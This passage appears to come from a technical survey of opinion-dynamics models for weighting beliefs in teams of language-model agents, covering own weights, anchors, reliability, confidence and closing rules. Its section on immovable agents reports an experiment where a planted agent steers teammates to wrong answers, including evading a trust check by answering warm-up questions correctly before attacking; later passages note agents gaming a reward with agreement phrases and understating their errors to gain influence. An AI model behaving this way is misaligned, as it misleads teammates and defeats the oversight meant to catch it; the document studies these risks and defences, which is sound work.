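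Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Social Power Games for Parallel Friedkin–Johnsen Models*, limit anchor weight in a different way. Each agent has a fixed total to divide among several separate discussions, so it has to give way on some issues to hold firm on others. They prove that a stable allocation exists, though there may be more than one. A team that has to settle several goals could similarly fix each agent's total own weight across them, which would let each agent show which goals matter most to it.

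An agent whose own weight is capped can still gain influence in other ways. Agent 1 could claim to want 100 per cent instead of 80, which would raise the equal-weight consensus from 40 to 45. It could also try to persuade its teammates to give it larger peer weights, which would raise its standing.

### An agent that never moves

As agent 1's own weight approaches one, its influence share approaches 100 per cent. At exactly one, the formula would divide by zero, so this case needs a separate argument. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply a result by Friedkin and Johnsen to it. Let x_s be the beliefs of the agents that never move and x_a the final beliefs of the open agents. W_a contains the weights the open agents give themselves and one another, and W_s contains the weights they give the agents that never move. Once the beliefs have settled,

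x_a = W_a x_a + W_s x_s, so x_a = (I − W_a)^(−1) W_s x_s

The open agents' starting beliefs do not affect the result. If only one agent never moves, the solution is for every open agent to hold that agent's belief, because a weighted average of identical numbers is the same number. This requires only that every open agent hears the immovable one, directly or through others, and that no agent has any anchor weight. Abedini and colleagues stress that the immovable agent need not be competent or highly trusted by its teammates.

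Open agents cannot prevent the takeover by raising their own weights, unless they raise them to one. Como and colleagues show that once at least one agent has an own weight of one, the own weights of the open agents affect only how quickly the team reaches its final beliefs, not what those beliefs are. If agent 1 never moves from 80, the teammates' average rises from 26.7 to 67 in ten rounds when their own weights are 0.6, but only to 42 when they are 0.9. Giving agent 1 less peer weight also slows the takeover. With own weights of 0.6, teammates who give agent 1 a twentieth of their openness instead of a third average 36 after ten rounds, but they too eventually reach 80.

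Abedini and colleagues tested how much this happens in teams of language models. They used six models and 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. They told one agent in each team to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer throughout ten rounds of discussion. They considered only questions that all the other agents answered correctly at the end of a discussion without this attacker, and measured how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

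In fully connected teams of six, the attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time. In a star, where every agent communicates only with a central hub, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time with the attacker at the hub and 24 per cent with the attacker elsewhere. If agents only averaged their views, the attack would eventually succeed every time in all three cases, and the attacker's position would affect only how quickly. The observed rates are probably not lower mainly because of a lack of time, since Abedini and colleagues report that beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. A model that also gives agents some anchor weight, which limits takeover, fitted the discussions well.

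Reducing the other agents' trust in the attacker helped over those ten rounds. In one defence, the system's owner scored every agent on ten warm-up questions and told the others how much to trust it. With Ministral-3-14B, the most vulnerable of the five models in this test, the attack's success rate fell from 49 to 21 per cent. The defence failed when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and attacked only afterwards. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the success rate to 95 per cent, from 9 per cent without any defence. Continuing to check a random fifth of the later questions reduced it to 15 per cent.

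Computing the updates in code gives a builder a simpler protection, because an agent then cannot refuse to change its belief. With an own weight of 0.6, agent 1's belief goes from 80 to 58.7 in the first round, whether or not the agent would have accepted the change.

### Ways to fill the matrix

The simplest method is French's plain mean of an agent's own belief and those it hears, which gives an agent with k neighbours an own weight of 1/(k + 1). In a fully connected team, this gives everyone the same influence. In other networks with two-way links, an agent's influence is proportional to k + 1, so well-connected agents have more influence even though their own weights are lower. If agent 1 exchanges beliefs with three agents who hear only agent 1, its own weight is 0.25 and theirs are 0.5, but it has 40 per cent of the influence and they have 20 per cent each.

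Metropolis weights remove this advantage. The two agents in each linked pair give each other the same weight, 1/(1 + k), where k is the larger of their neighbour counts. Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own view. In the star, each link has a weight of 0.25, so the hub gives its own view 0.25 and each of the other agents gives its own view 0.75. The hub has three times the standing of any other agent but is also three times as open, so all four have equal influence.

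This works in any connected network with two-way links. Because the weights in each pair match, every agent receives as much total weight as it gives out, so the team's mean stays fixed. Abedini and colleagues caution that this assumption is restrictive for language models because such a fixed matrix doesn't account for how persuasive or long-winded each agent is. Equal influence is therefore assured only when code does the averaging.

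Metropolis weights determine each agent's own weight, and the hub in the example gives its own belief a weight of only 0.25. A designer can adjust these weights by multiplying every agent's openness by the same factor, which leaves the influence shares unchanged. Halving openness in the star raises the hub's own weight to 0.625 and the others' to 0.875. All four agents then give their own beliefs more than half the weight, and the team still ends at 40.

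Agents can also report their own weights, which gives the most influence to those that claim the most confidence. The next table compares the methods when agent 1 is the hub of the star.

| Method | Hub's own weight | Others' own weight | Hub's influence share | Budget consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight on every belief heard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 40% | 48.0 |
| Metropolis weights | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 40.0 |
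| Same own weight for all | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 53.3 |
| Reported weights, hub claims more | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 69.3 |

Reported weights are risky when agents have competing goals. A compromise is to let agents report only their peer weights while the designer sets the own weights. An agent can then raise its own standing only indirectly, by giving more weight to teammates who pass more influence back to it. In Yun and Croitoru's example, the first drone would raise its standing only from 40.5 to 40.9 per cent by giving all its openness to the third drone.

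The DeGroot-Friedkin model offers another method for a team that discusses many issues. Each agent's own weight in a discussion equals its influence share in the previous one. Suppose the budget team starts with own weights of 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.6 for each of the other three. Agent 1's influence share is 57 per cent in the first discussion, then 40, 31, 27 and 26 per cent in the next four. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* proves that, unless one agent holds all the power, the effect of the initial own weights fades exponentially fast and the peer weights alone determine influence.

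The shares end up equal only if every agent receives as much total peer weight as it gives out, according to a result described in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020). The fully connected budget team meets this condition, but the star does not. If all four agents in the star start with an own weight of 0.25, the hub's influence share is 50 per cent in the first discussion and 62.5, 70 and 75 per cent in the next three, and keeps rising towards 100.

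## Matching own weight to reliability

None of these ways of filling the matrix uses a record of which agents are usually right. For estimates and forecasts, a designer can keep such a record and give the more reliable agents higher own weights, which gives them more influence.

### The openness rule

Suppose the four agents estimate how much of the budget testing will use, and each estimate equals the true figure plus an error. Assume that the errors are unbiased, so that they average zero over many projects, and independent, so that knowing one agent's error would not help anyone guess another's. The error variance of agent i, σ_i², is then the average of its squared errors. The consensus is also unbiased, and its variance is

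V = Σ_i π_i² σ_i²

where π_i is agent i's influence share. Moving a little influence from agent i to agent j lowers V at a rate of 2π_iσ_i² and raises it at a rate of 2π_jσ_j². If the two rates differ, moving influence one way or the other reduces V further. At the minimum, π_iσ_i² must therefore be the same for every agent, so the best influence share is proportional to 1/σ_i². Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, prove this formally.

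With equal peer weights, influence is proportional to one divided by openness. Matching that to 1/σ_i² gives the rule for own weight:

1 − d_i = k σ_i²

The constant k is the same for the whole team. An agent whose errors are typically twice as large should be four times as open, because the rule uses squared errors. If the agents differ in standing, the right-hand side becomes k c_i σ_i², so an agent with high standing should be more open than its accuracy alone would require.

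Suppose agent 1's estimates typically miss by 10 points and the other three agents' by 20. Their error variances are then 100 and 400 squared points, a ratio of 1 to 4. Own weights of 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.6 for each of the others give openness of 0.1 and 0.4, which is the same ratio, as the rule requires.

| Weights | Agent 1's influence share | Consensus variance | Typical error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
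| 0.9 for agent 1, 0.6 for the others | 57% | 0.57 | 7.6 |
| Same own weight for all | 25% | 0.81 | 9.0 |
| Agent 1 alone | 100% | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 for agent 4, 0.6 for the others | 14% | 1.49 | 12.2 |

The three weaker agents are worth including because they cut agent 1's typical error by about a quarter. But if one of them has the 0.9 weight, the team does worse than agent 1 would alone.

Only the ratios between agents' openness affect the consensus, so a designer can choose k small enough that every agent gives its own belief more than half the weight. When reliability varies a lot, the most reliable agent's own weight must then be close to one. For example, if the other agents' errors were typically five times as large as agent 1's and their own weights were 0.6, agent 1's own weight would have to be 0.984.

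### When the reliability estimates are wrong

A designer never knows the variances exactly, but the rule still helps even when the designer badly misjudges how much better one agent is. In the example, agent 1 should be a quarter as open as its teammates, but making it less open by any factor between 1 and 25 works better than giving all agents equal own weights.

Mistakes about *which* agent is better raise the variance much more. Suppose the designer knows that one agent has a variance of 1 and the other three have a variance of 4, but isn't sure which one is better. Giving the weight of 0.9 to the wrong agent raises the variance from 0.57 to 1.49. The designer would have to pick the right agent about 74 per cent of the time to do better on average than by treating all four alike.

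This helps to explain why plain averages are hard to beat in practice. According to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, errors accumulate when estimating the relative accuracy of many judges, though this may be less of a problem with only two. If an agent's errors follow a bell curve, a designer who estimates their variance from eight past projects will typically be off by about 50 per cent, or by about 20 per cent with fifty projects. Eight projects may be enough to notice a fourfold difference in variance between agents, but not a difference of a fifth. Equal own weights are safer when the difference is too small to detect.

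Bias is harder to deal with. If every agent underestimates testing costs by 5 points, so does the consensus, whatever the weights. If only agent 1 is biased, its high own weight passes most of that bias to the team. With the weights in the example, a constant bias of about 9.6 points in agent 1's estimates cancels the advantage over equal weights, measured by average squared error. A designer who calculates only the spread of each agent's errors would miss this bias, because a constant error has no spread.

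Counting near misses can also favour the wrong agents. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (Eger, 2018) models agents that discuss many topics, learn the truth after each one, and then add a fixed amount to the weight of every agent that came within a set distance of the truth. Large teams reach the truth after enough topics if all the agents are unbiased, but the consensus can end up arbitrarily far from it if enough agents have biased starting beliefs.

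For example, suppose one kind of agent overestimates by 15 points on average with a spread of 5, and another is unbiased with a spread of 30. The first kind lands within 20 points of the truth 84 per cent of the time and the second half the time, so the first scores higher if agents are judged by how often they come that close. The first kind may be the better choice for a single estimate. But the average of 25 agents of the second kind typically misses by 6 points if their errors are independent, while the average of 25 of the first kind still overestimates by 15.

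### Errors that agents share

Independent errors are a doubtful assumption for a team of language models, especially if they are copies of the same one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drew five answers to each question from a single model. With Qwen-2.5-7B, whose answers were right about three quarters of the time, each set of five contained 1.45 different answers on average. If the errors had been independent, all five answers would have been wrong on about 0.1 per cent of questions, but they were all wrong on 21 per cent. Hard questions are hard for every copy, which explains part of the gap but doesn't make the team's answers more reliable.

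Razaq and Altafini extend the formula for the best influence shares to errors that tend to occur together. Let K be the matrix with the error variances on its diagonal and the covariances between agents elsewhere, and let **1** be a column of ones. The best shares are

π* = K⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**)

In one example, three agents are equally accurate, but the first two always make the same error. The best shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the two duplicates together count as one agent. If each agent weights its peers equally, the third should give its peers half as much total weight as each of the others does, for instance with an own weight of 0.8 against their 0.6.

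The same reasoning applies to a team with three copies of one model and a fourth agent built on another. Suppose all four are equally accurate, but the copies always err together while the fourth errs independently. The fourth should then have half of the influence. If the copies have own weights of 0.6, the fourth needs an own weight of 0.87. An agent can therefore deserve a higher own weight because it makes different mistakes from the others, even if it doesn't make fewer.

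Shared errors also strengthen the case for a reliable agent to give its own belief more weight. The next table uses the variances of 1, 4, 4 and 4 again and assumes the same correlation between every pair of agents.

| Correlation | Variance with equal own weights | Variance with 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Lowest possible variance | Agent 1's best share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 57% |
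| 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the team does best to adopt agent 1's estimate and ignore the three weaker agents. Above 0.5, the weaker agents' ideal shares become negative. Razaq and Altafini illustrate this with two agents whose error variances are 2 and 60 and whose errors have a correlation of about 0.9. The second agent tends to make the first one's mistakes on a larger scale, so subtracting some of its estimate helps to correct them. The ideal weights are 1.19 and −0.19, which reduce the variance to 0.48. A team that keeps its own weights and peer weights between 0 and 1 can't give any agent a negative share, so it would do best to ignore the second agent and accept a variance of 2.

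If the copies are equally accurate and equally correlated, there is no reason to vary how much weight each gives its own belief. Adding more copies also doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.5, the consensus of four copies has 0.63 times the variance of a single copy, and adding more can't reduce that ratio below 0.5.

A designer can instead try to make the starting answers more varied. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers per question and kept the five that differed most. With Qwen, the starting set included at least one correct answer for 91 per cent of questions, up from 79 per cent. Some of this gain comes from drawing twice as many answers, and a correct answer helps only if the agents then favour it in discussion.

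### How people weight their own estimates

In a typical experiment on advice, a person makes an estimate, sees one or more other people's estimates and then gives a final figure. People usually give others' opinions too little weight compared with their own, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes this as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

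The right weight is often hard to determine. *Context of advice* points out that many experiments use expert advisers, so even a participant who weighted the advice and their own view equally would be giving the advice too little weight. Where researchers can work out the correct weight, as in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies, people still give advice less weight than they should.

The more people overweight their own views, the more accuracy they lose. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their views equally halves the error variance. An own weight of 0.7 reduces it by 42 per cent, and 0.8 by 32 per cent. Moderate self-preference therefore loses fairly little accuracy when there is only one adviser.

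Keeping a fixed own weight can lead to larger errors with more advisers, because the best own weight falls as their number grows. If a person always uses an own weight of one half, the variance is 13 per cent above the best possible with two equally accurate advisers, and more than two and a half times the best possible with eight.

People also decide which opinions to listen to by comparing them with their own. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants saw two, four or eight opinions and heavily discounted those furthest from their starting estimates. The advice still improved their estimates a lot, though less than it could have. Ignoring outliers can be sensible, but these participants measured distance from their own estimates rather than from the group's. On the budget team, agent 1, which estimated 80, and agent 4, which estimated 10, would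 have ignored each other's estimates.

People seem to prefer their own estimate partly because it is their own. In an experiment described in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), people sometimes revised their own estimate after seeing another and sometimes combined estimates from other people. They often ignored the other estimate when revising their own but averaged when combining other people's, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. For human groups, this is a reason to have someone outside the group, or a formula, set the weights.

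These results matter less for a team that keeps averaging until it agrees. In an advice experiment, the participant revises only once, so any overweighting remains in the final answer. If four equally accurate agents all use an own weight of 0.8, each agent's error variance falls to 65 per cent of its starting value after one round, 47 per cent after two and 28 per cent after five. It approaches 25 per cent, which an equal average would reach in one round. Overweighting makes the final view less accurate when the agents who overweight themselves most are not the most reliable.

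### Whether accurate people revise less

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether more accurate people also hold on to their estimates more. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as judging the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar, and paid them for the accuracy of their final answers. Each of 13 trials used two networks of 40 people. In one, everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other, a highly connected person was at the centre. Participants gave an estimate and then revised it twice, each time after seeing their neighbours' average estimate. Control groups revised twice without seeing anyone else's estimates.

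In the networks with equal connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, the average person's error by 23 per cent, and the error of the group's mean by 10 per cent. If the weight people give their own estimates is unrelated to their accuracy, the averaging model does not predict the drop in the group mean's error, because the errors of people who give their own estimates more weight should cancel out.

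Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to how people revised. People with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. But inaccurate people also tend to start further from their neighbours, so they would revise more even if they gave their own belief the same weight as accurate people did. When the researchers adjusted for that distance, the correlation fell to 0.25. Less accurate people did tend to give themselves less weight, but this tendency explains only about 6 per cent of the variation that remains after the adjustment.

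In the centralised networks, the group's mean improved if the central person's estimate was on the same side of it as the true answer, and got worse otherwise. More accurate people held more firmly to their own estimates, but this could not make up for such unequal influence.

The mean may also improve only on certain tasks. When similar networks made financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate, but the groups settled on the plain mean of their starting estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of a network's centralisation depends on how the starting estimates are distributed, so neither alone is enough to predict the outcome. A designer shouldn't rely on agents to find the right own weights merely because some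 human groups come close.

### Weighting by stated confidence

An agent's record gives its average reliability, but the agent may know that a particular question is unusually easy or hard for it, and could convey this by stating its confidence. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) studied how 59 people revised their answers to 15 factual questions after seeing another person's opinion and confidence. They built a simple model of this behaviour, in which repeated exchanges can make opinions converge or split. The guarantee of agreement for fixed weights need not hold when weights change with each exchange.

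Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to multi-agent debate, in which language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Their theory builds on a model by Choi and colleagues (2025). Each agent keeps a running count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. In each round the agent adds the answers it sees to its counts. If its counts total S and it adds Δ, its belief p in the correct answer becomes

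p′ = [S/(S + Δ)] p + [Δ/(S + Δ)] q

where q is the correct answer's share of what the agent added. The first fraction is an own weight, and it rises as the counts grow. An agent that starts with a total of 10 and adds five answers per round has an own weight of 0.67 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.8 in the third.

When every answer counts equally, discussion alone does not change the expected belief in the correct answer from round to round. Zhu and colleagues instead weight each answer by its stated confidence. Five answers with a confidence of 0.2 each then add only 1 to the total, which raises the agent's own weight in the first round to 0.91. The researchers prove that, with this weighting, the expected belief in the correct answer increases over the rounds if correct answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones.

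How much it increases depends on the gap. Suppose 60 per cent of the answers in a round are correct.

| Confidence in correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Correct answers' share of the added weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 54% |

Agents that are nearly certain of everything gain almost nothing from sharing their confidence, even if they are slightly more certain when they are right. If they are more certain when they are wrong, confidence weighting makes the team worse.

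Models that haven't been trained to report accurate confidence are close to the useless end of this range. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a model gives a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. On difficult questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 58 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B scored 64 per cent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the models when their confidence matched their correctness, both scored about 76 per cent. Their stated confidence still differed from their accuracy by 15 to 17 percentage points on average.

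In the main experiment, five copies of one model debated for five rounds, then took a majority vote. The researchers also trained the models to use one another's confidence when revising. They tested Qwen and Llama on six benchmarks and also reported separate scores for two subjects within one of them, for a total of eight scores per model. Debate with confidence beat ordinary debate on all 16 scores, by an average of 5.2 percentage points for Qwen and 3.8 for Llama. It beat a majority vote without debate by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama, though one score was slightly lower.

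Some of that gain comes from the additional training rather than from confidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to choose the best answer without any reward for confidence, which allows a fairer comparison. When both versions started from the more varied sets of answers, confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. These gains are useful but small, and the models are far smaller than current frontier systems.

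Training also unexpectedly led some agents to stop engaging with their teammates' reasoning or confidence and give only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". These phrases show that an agent mentions its teammates, but an agent could learn to say them while still giving its own belief nearly all the weight.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. Zhu and colleagues cite Lin and Hooi (2025) as an example and describe this approach's improvements as limited. They name poor calibration as a limitation but did not measure how much of their own gain it would remove.

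For numerical estimates, the openness rule can be used to calculate the damage from understated errors. Suppose each agent states its typical error, and code sets its openness in proportion to the square of that figure. If all four agents state half their true error, the mistakes cancel and the consensus is unaffected. If only agent 4 does so, claiming 10 points instead of 20, its own weight rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the consensus variance rises from 0.57 to 0.88, which is already worse than with equal weights. If it claims 5 points, its own weight rises to 0.975, it has 73 per cent of the influence, and the variance reaches 2.17.

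A designer can reduce this risk by comparing the size of error each agent has claimed in the past with its actual errors. If agent 4's errors have typically been four times as large as it claimed, the code should multiply the next error it claims by four before setting its openness. The agent can still signal which questions it finds hard, but it gains no influence from being consistently overconfident.

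## Keeping initial goals through the discussion

An agent should give up a poor estimate when its teammates know better, but a designer may want it to keep at least part of a goal until the discussion ends. Giving the agent's own belief a high weight delays the loss of that goal but doesn't prevent it.

### What is left of a starting belief after each round

When all the agents have the same own weight and treat their teammates alike, every agent's distance from the team's mean shrinks by the same factor in each round. Call that factor λ. In a team of four,

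λ = (4d − 1)/3

and after t rounds an agent's own starting belief makes up this share of its current view:

1/4 + (3/4)λ^t

When an agent gives its own belief a weight of 0.8, λ is 0.733. The share falls to 55 per cent after three rounds and 28 per cent after ten, and approaches 25 per cent as the rounds continue.

A designer who knows when the discussion will stop can use this formula to choose the own weight. For an agent's starting belief to make up half of its final view, the own weight must be 0.77 if the discussion lasts three rounds and 0.92 if it lasts ten. In both cases, a third of the team's original disagreement remains at the end, so the budget figures still span 23 points.

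That leftover disagreement is unavoidable if all four agents are to keep more than a quarter of their own goals. Once a team agrees, all its members hold the same mixture of starting beliefs, so one agent can keep more than a quarter of its own goal only if at least one teammate keeps less than a quarter.

### Adding an anchor

Friedkin and Johnsen's model makes this possible by giving each agent's starting belief an anchor weight, θ_i, in every update:

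x_i(t+1) = θ_i x_i(0) + (1 − θ_i)[d_i x_i(t) + (1 − d_i) Σ_j c_ij x_j(t)]

The part in square brackets is the ordinary averaging rule. With an own weight of 0.8 and an anchor weight of 0.2, agent 1's first update is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 69.3 = 71.5. In the next round its current belief is 71.5, but the anchor still pulls it towards 80.

The beliefs eventually reach a rest point, where further rounds change nothing. If Θ is the matrix with the anchor weights on its diagonal and W contains the own and peer weights, the resting beliefs x* satisfy

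x* = Θx(0) + (I − Θ)Wx*, so x* = [I − (I − Θ)W]⁻¹ Θx(0)

According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, a team always reaches a single rest point if and only if every agent either has an anchor or hears, directly or through others, from an agent that has one. If some agent does neither, according to *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015), some subgroup follows the plain averaging rule and ignores everyone else.

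Solving the equation for a single agent shows what its own weight contributes. If p_i is the weighted average of its teammates' resting beliefs, then

x_i* = [θ_i x_i(0) + (1 − θ_i)(1 − d_i)p_i] / [1 − (1 − θ_i)d_i]

Raising an agent's own weight helps it keep its starting belief only if it also has an anchor. With an anchor weight of 0.2 and an own weight of 0.8, the agent settles at 0.56 times its starting belief plus 0.44 times its teammates' average. If its own weight drops to 0.25, which is equal averaging in a team of four, those multipliers become 0.25 and 0.75. Without an anchor, they are 0 and 1 for any own weight below one.

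If all the agents use the same weights, the fraction of the original spread that survives is

θ / [1 − (1 − θ)λ]

At an anchor weight of 0.2, the team keeps 20 per cent of its initial spread of views under equal averaging and 48 per cent at an own weight of 0.8. With an own weight of 0.8, the budget team settles at 59.4, 40, 35.2 and 25.5. The next table gives the share of an agent's view that comes from its own starting belief.

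| Weights used by all four agents | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own weight 0.8, no anchor | 80% | 55% | 41% | 28% | 25% |
| Own weight 0.95, no anchor | 95% | 86% | 78% | 63% | 25% |
| Own weight 0.25, anchor weight 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Own weight 0.8, anchor weight 0.2 | 84% | 69% | 64% | 61% | 61% |

For the first ten rounds, an agent with an own weight of 0.95 and no anchor keeps more of its starting belief than an agent with the combination in the last row, so a short test could make the two look equally protective.

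Different combinations of anchor weight and own weight can lead to the same resting beliefs. An anchor weight of 0.56 with no own weight also takes the budget team to 59.4, 40, 35.2 and 25.5. It brings agent 1 within half a point of its resting belief in two rounds, whereas an anchor weight of 0.2 with an own weight of 0.8 leaves it 1.4 points away after five. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, likewise notes that strong attachment to initial opinions can make beliefs settle sooner. If the only aim is to protect goals, raising the anchor weight achieves it in fewer rounds than raising the own weight.

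Published uses of the model need careful reading because its original version used one number for both weights. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) explains that Friedkin and Johnsen set each person's anchor weight equal to their own weight to keep the model simple in empirical work. In that version, an own weight of 0.8 also means an anchor weight of 0.8, and the budget team keeps 94 per cent of its spread. With the same own weight, the team keeps 48 per cent if the anchor weight is 0.2 and none if there is no anchor.

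In a model with anchors, beliefs stay within the range of the starting beliefs. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) considers this a weakness of the model as a description of language-model agents.

### Anchoring some agents more than others

If only one agent has an anchor, the whole team ends at that agent's starting belief. *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations* (Bernardo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that when everyone hears everyone else, the starting beliefs of agents without anchors have no effect on where the discussion settles. If agent 1 had an anchor weight of 0.01 and the others had none, the budget team would move to its starting belief of 80, though very slowly. A designer who wants to protect one agent's goal without imposing it on the rest has to anchor the others as well.

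The agents' final views also depend on the relative sizes of their anchor weights. Suppose all four agents have own weights of 0.8, and agent 1's anchor weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the others stay at 0.2. The agents' views then settle at 69.8, 42.2, 37.4 and 27.7, and their mean rises from 40 to 44.3.

Since there is no consensus, an agent's influence share needs a wider definition. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe Friedkin's solution of averaging the weight of an agent's starting belief over all the final views. By this measure, agent 1's share rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

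### What the remaining disagreement costs

At the rest point, the agents disagree more than is best for them as a group. Suppose each agent is penalised for its squared distance from its starting belief and from each teammate's view, in proportion to the weights. At the rest point, no agent can reduce its own penalty by moving alone. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) points out that the team's total penalty could still be lower, because an agent that stops there also leaves its teammates with larger penalties.

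For the budget team with anchor weights of 0.2 and own weights of 0.8, the total is lowest when 32 per cent of the original spread remains, with beliefs of 52.8, 40, 36.8 and 30.4. The team actually settles with 48 per cent of the spread remaining, which makes the total 12 per cent higher than this minimum.

The more practical drawback is that a team that waits for agreement may wait forever. If agreement means that all the team's figures are within 5 points of one another, then with an own weight of 0.8, the anchor weight can be at most 0.02. With stronger anchors, the team needs a closing rule to turn several final views into one decision.

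| Closing rule | Budget for testing |
| --- | --- |
| Mean of the final views | 40.0 |
| Median of the final views | 37.6 |
| Agent 1 decides | 59.4 |
| Agent 4 decides | 25.5 |

When all agents use the same weights, discussion changes what each agent thinks but not the mean of their views. A team that decides by averaging its final views could therefore skip the discussion and reach the same decision.

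The median represents a vote in which each agent prefers whichever proposal is closer to its own figure. It is harder to manipulate than the mean. If agent 1 exaggerates its goal by 20 points, the median rises by 2.6 points, about half as much as the mean does.

A decider named from within the team is anchored to its own initial goal. Naming agent 1 rather than agent 4 makes a 34-point difference, so when goals conflict, the decider should come from outside the team.

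### Evidence on closing rules

Experiments with language models have compared closing rules on questions with right answers, so their results apply more to pooling estimates than to settling goals. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3 8B debate with different expert personas and changed only the closing rule. They tested four kinds of vote and three levels of required agreement.

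Voting did much better than consensus on two of the three reasoning tasks, averaging 54.8 per cent against 28.4 on murder mysteries and 56.7 against 43.6 on reading comprehension. The two methods scored almost the same on the third. Consensus did better on all three knowledge tests, but by only 1.3 to 4.9 points, and scores often varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

The voting averages exclude approval voting, in which agents may support any number of answers. It failed to produce a decision in 59 per cent of cases because the agents often approved every answer. The final decision rule for agreeable agents should therefore require them to choose between answers.

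A related thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), also tested a judge, a designated agent that picks the final answer. Like voting, the judge worked better on logic-based tasks, while consensus worked better on knowledge tasks.

The best rule may also depend on model size. *L-MAD* (2026) found that in debates about legal questions, consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting did significantly better for models with about 8 billion. When the smaller models had to agree, they often adopted the dominant line of reasoning uncritically. So the advantage of voting in Kaesberg and colleagues' main experiment may not extend to much larger models.

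### Repeating the discussion

A team can also close the gap by holding another discussion in which each agent's new anchor is its resting belief from the last one. With anchor weights of 0.2 and own weights of 0.8, the budget team's spread falls from 70 points to 34, 16, 8 and 4 over four discussions. The team comes to agree, but the original goals fade again because each new discussion replaces the anchors that preserved them.

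Repetition also magnifies differences between anchors. Razaq and Altafini give the influence shares for such a series. Combined with the formula for own weights, they are proportional to

c_i θ_i / [(1 − d_i)(1 − θ_i)]

where c_i is the agent's standing in the peer weights. If agent 1 has an anchor weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2, its share is 47 per cent and the team agrees on 51.8. After a single discussion its share was 33 per cent and the mean was 44.3.

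Bernardo and colleagues used a series of this kind to model the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. They covered 295 meetings between 2001 and 2015 and treated the countries that spoke at a meeting as the stubborn ones. The simulated opinions came close to consensus over about the same period as the real talks. The match is only suggestive, because the opinions are abstract numbers that don't correspond to positions on any particular climate issue.

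In their model, more stubborn agents take longer to agree. This is compatible with Boudourides's point about speed, because when agents hold strongly to their initial goals, each discussion settles sooner but leaves more disagreement for the next one.

Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, add a vote after each discussion. The result is the median of the final views, and each agent compares it with its own view. An agent within a set distance of the median, called the acceptance threshold, keeps a moderate anchor weight in the next discussion. An agent further away has an anchor weight of one, so its view does not move at all. Before the first discussion, the agents make the same comparison with the median of the starting beliefs.

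Wang and colleagues prove that the beliefs settle if every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly. They also prove that the team reaches consensus if the threshold is at least half the initial spread. With a lower threshold, consensus depends on the network and the starting beliefs. For example, with a threshold of 20 points, agents 1 and 4 do not move, agents 2 and 3 end at 45, and the budget team stays divided.

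When the team does agree, the feedback can greatly favour a dissenter. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one agent starts at 1 and four start at 0, with moderate anchor weights of 0.1. They agree on 0.2 without the votes and 0.71 with them, so the dissenter's share rises from one fifth to five sevenths. The dissenter stays at 1 in the first discussion while the others rise to 0.64, and it begins to compromise only after they have moved most of the way towards it.

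The same thing happens in the budget team with a threshold of 35 points, half its spread. Agent 1 starts 45 points from the median and does not move for two discussions. By then its teammates have reached 49.9, 47.5 and 42.9, and the team eventually agrees on 55.1 instead of 40.

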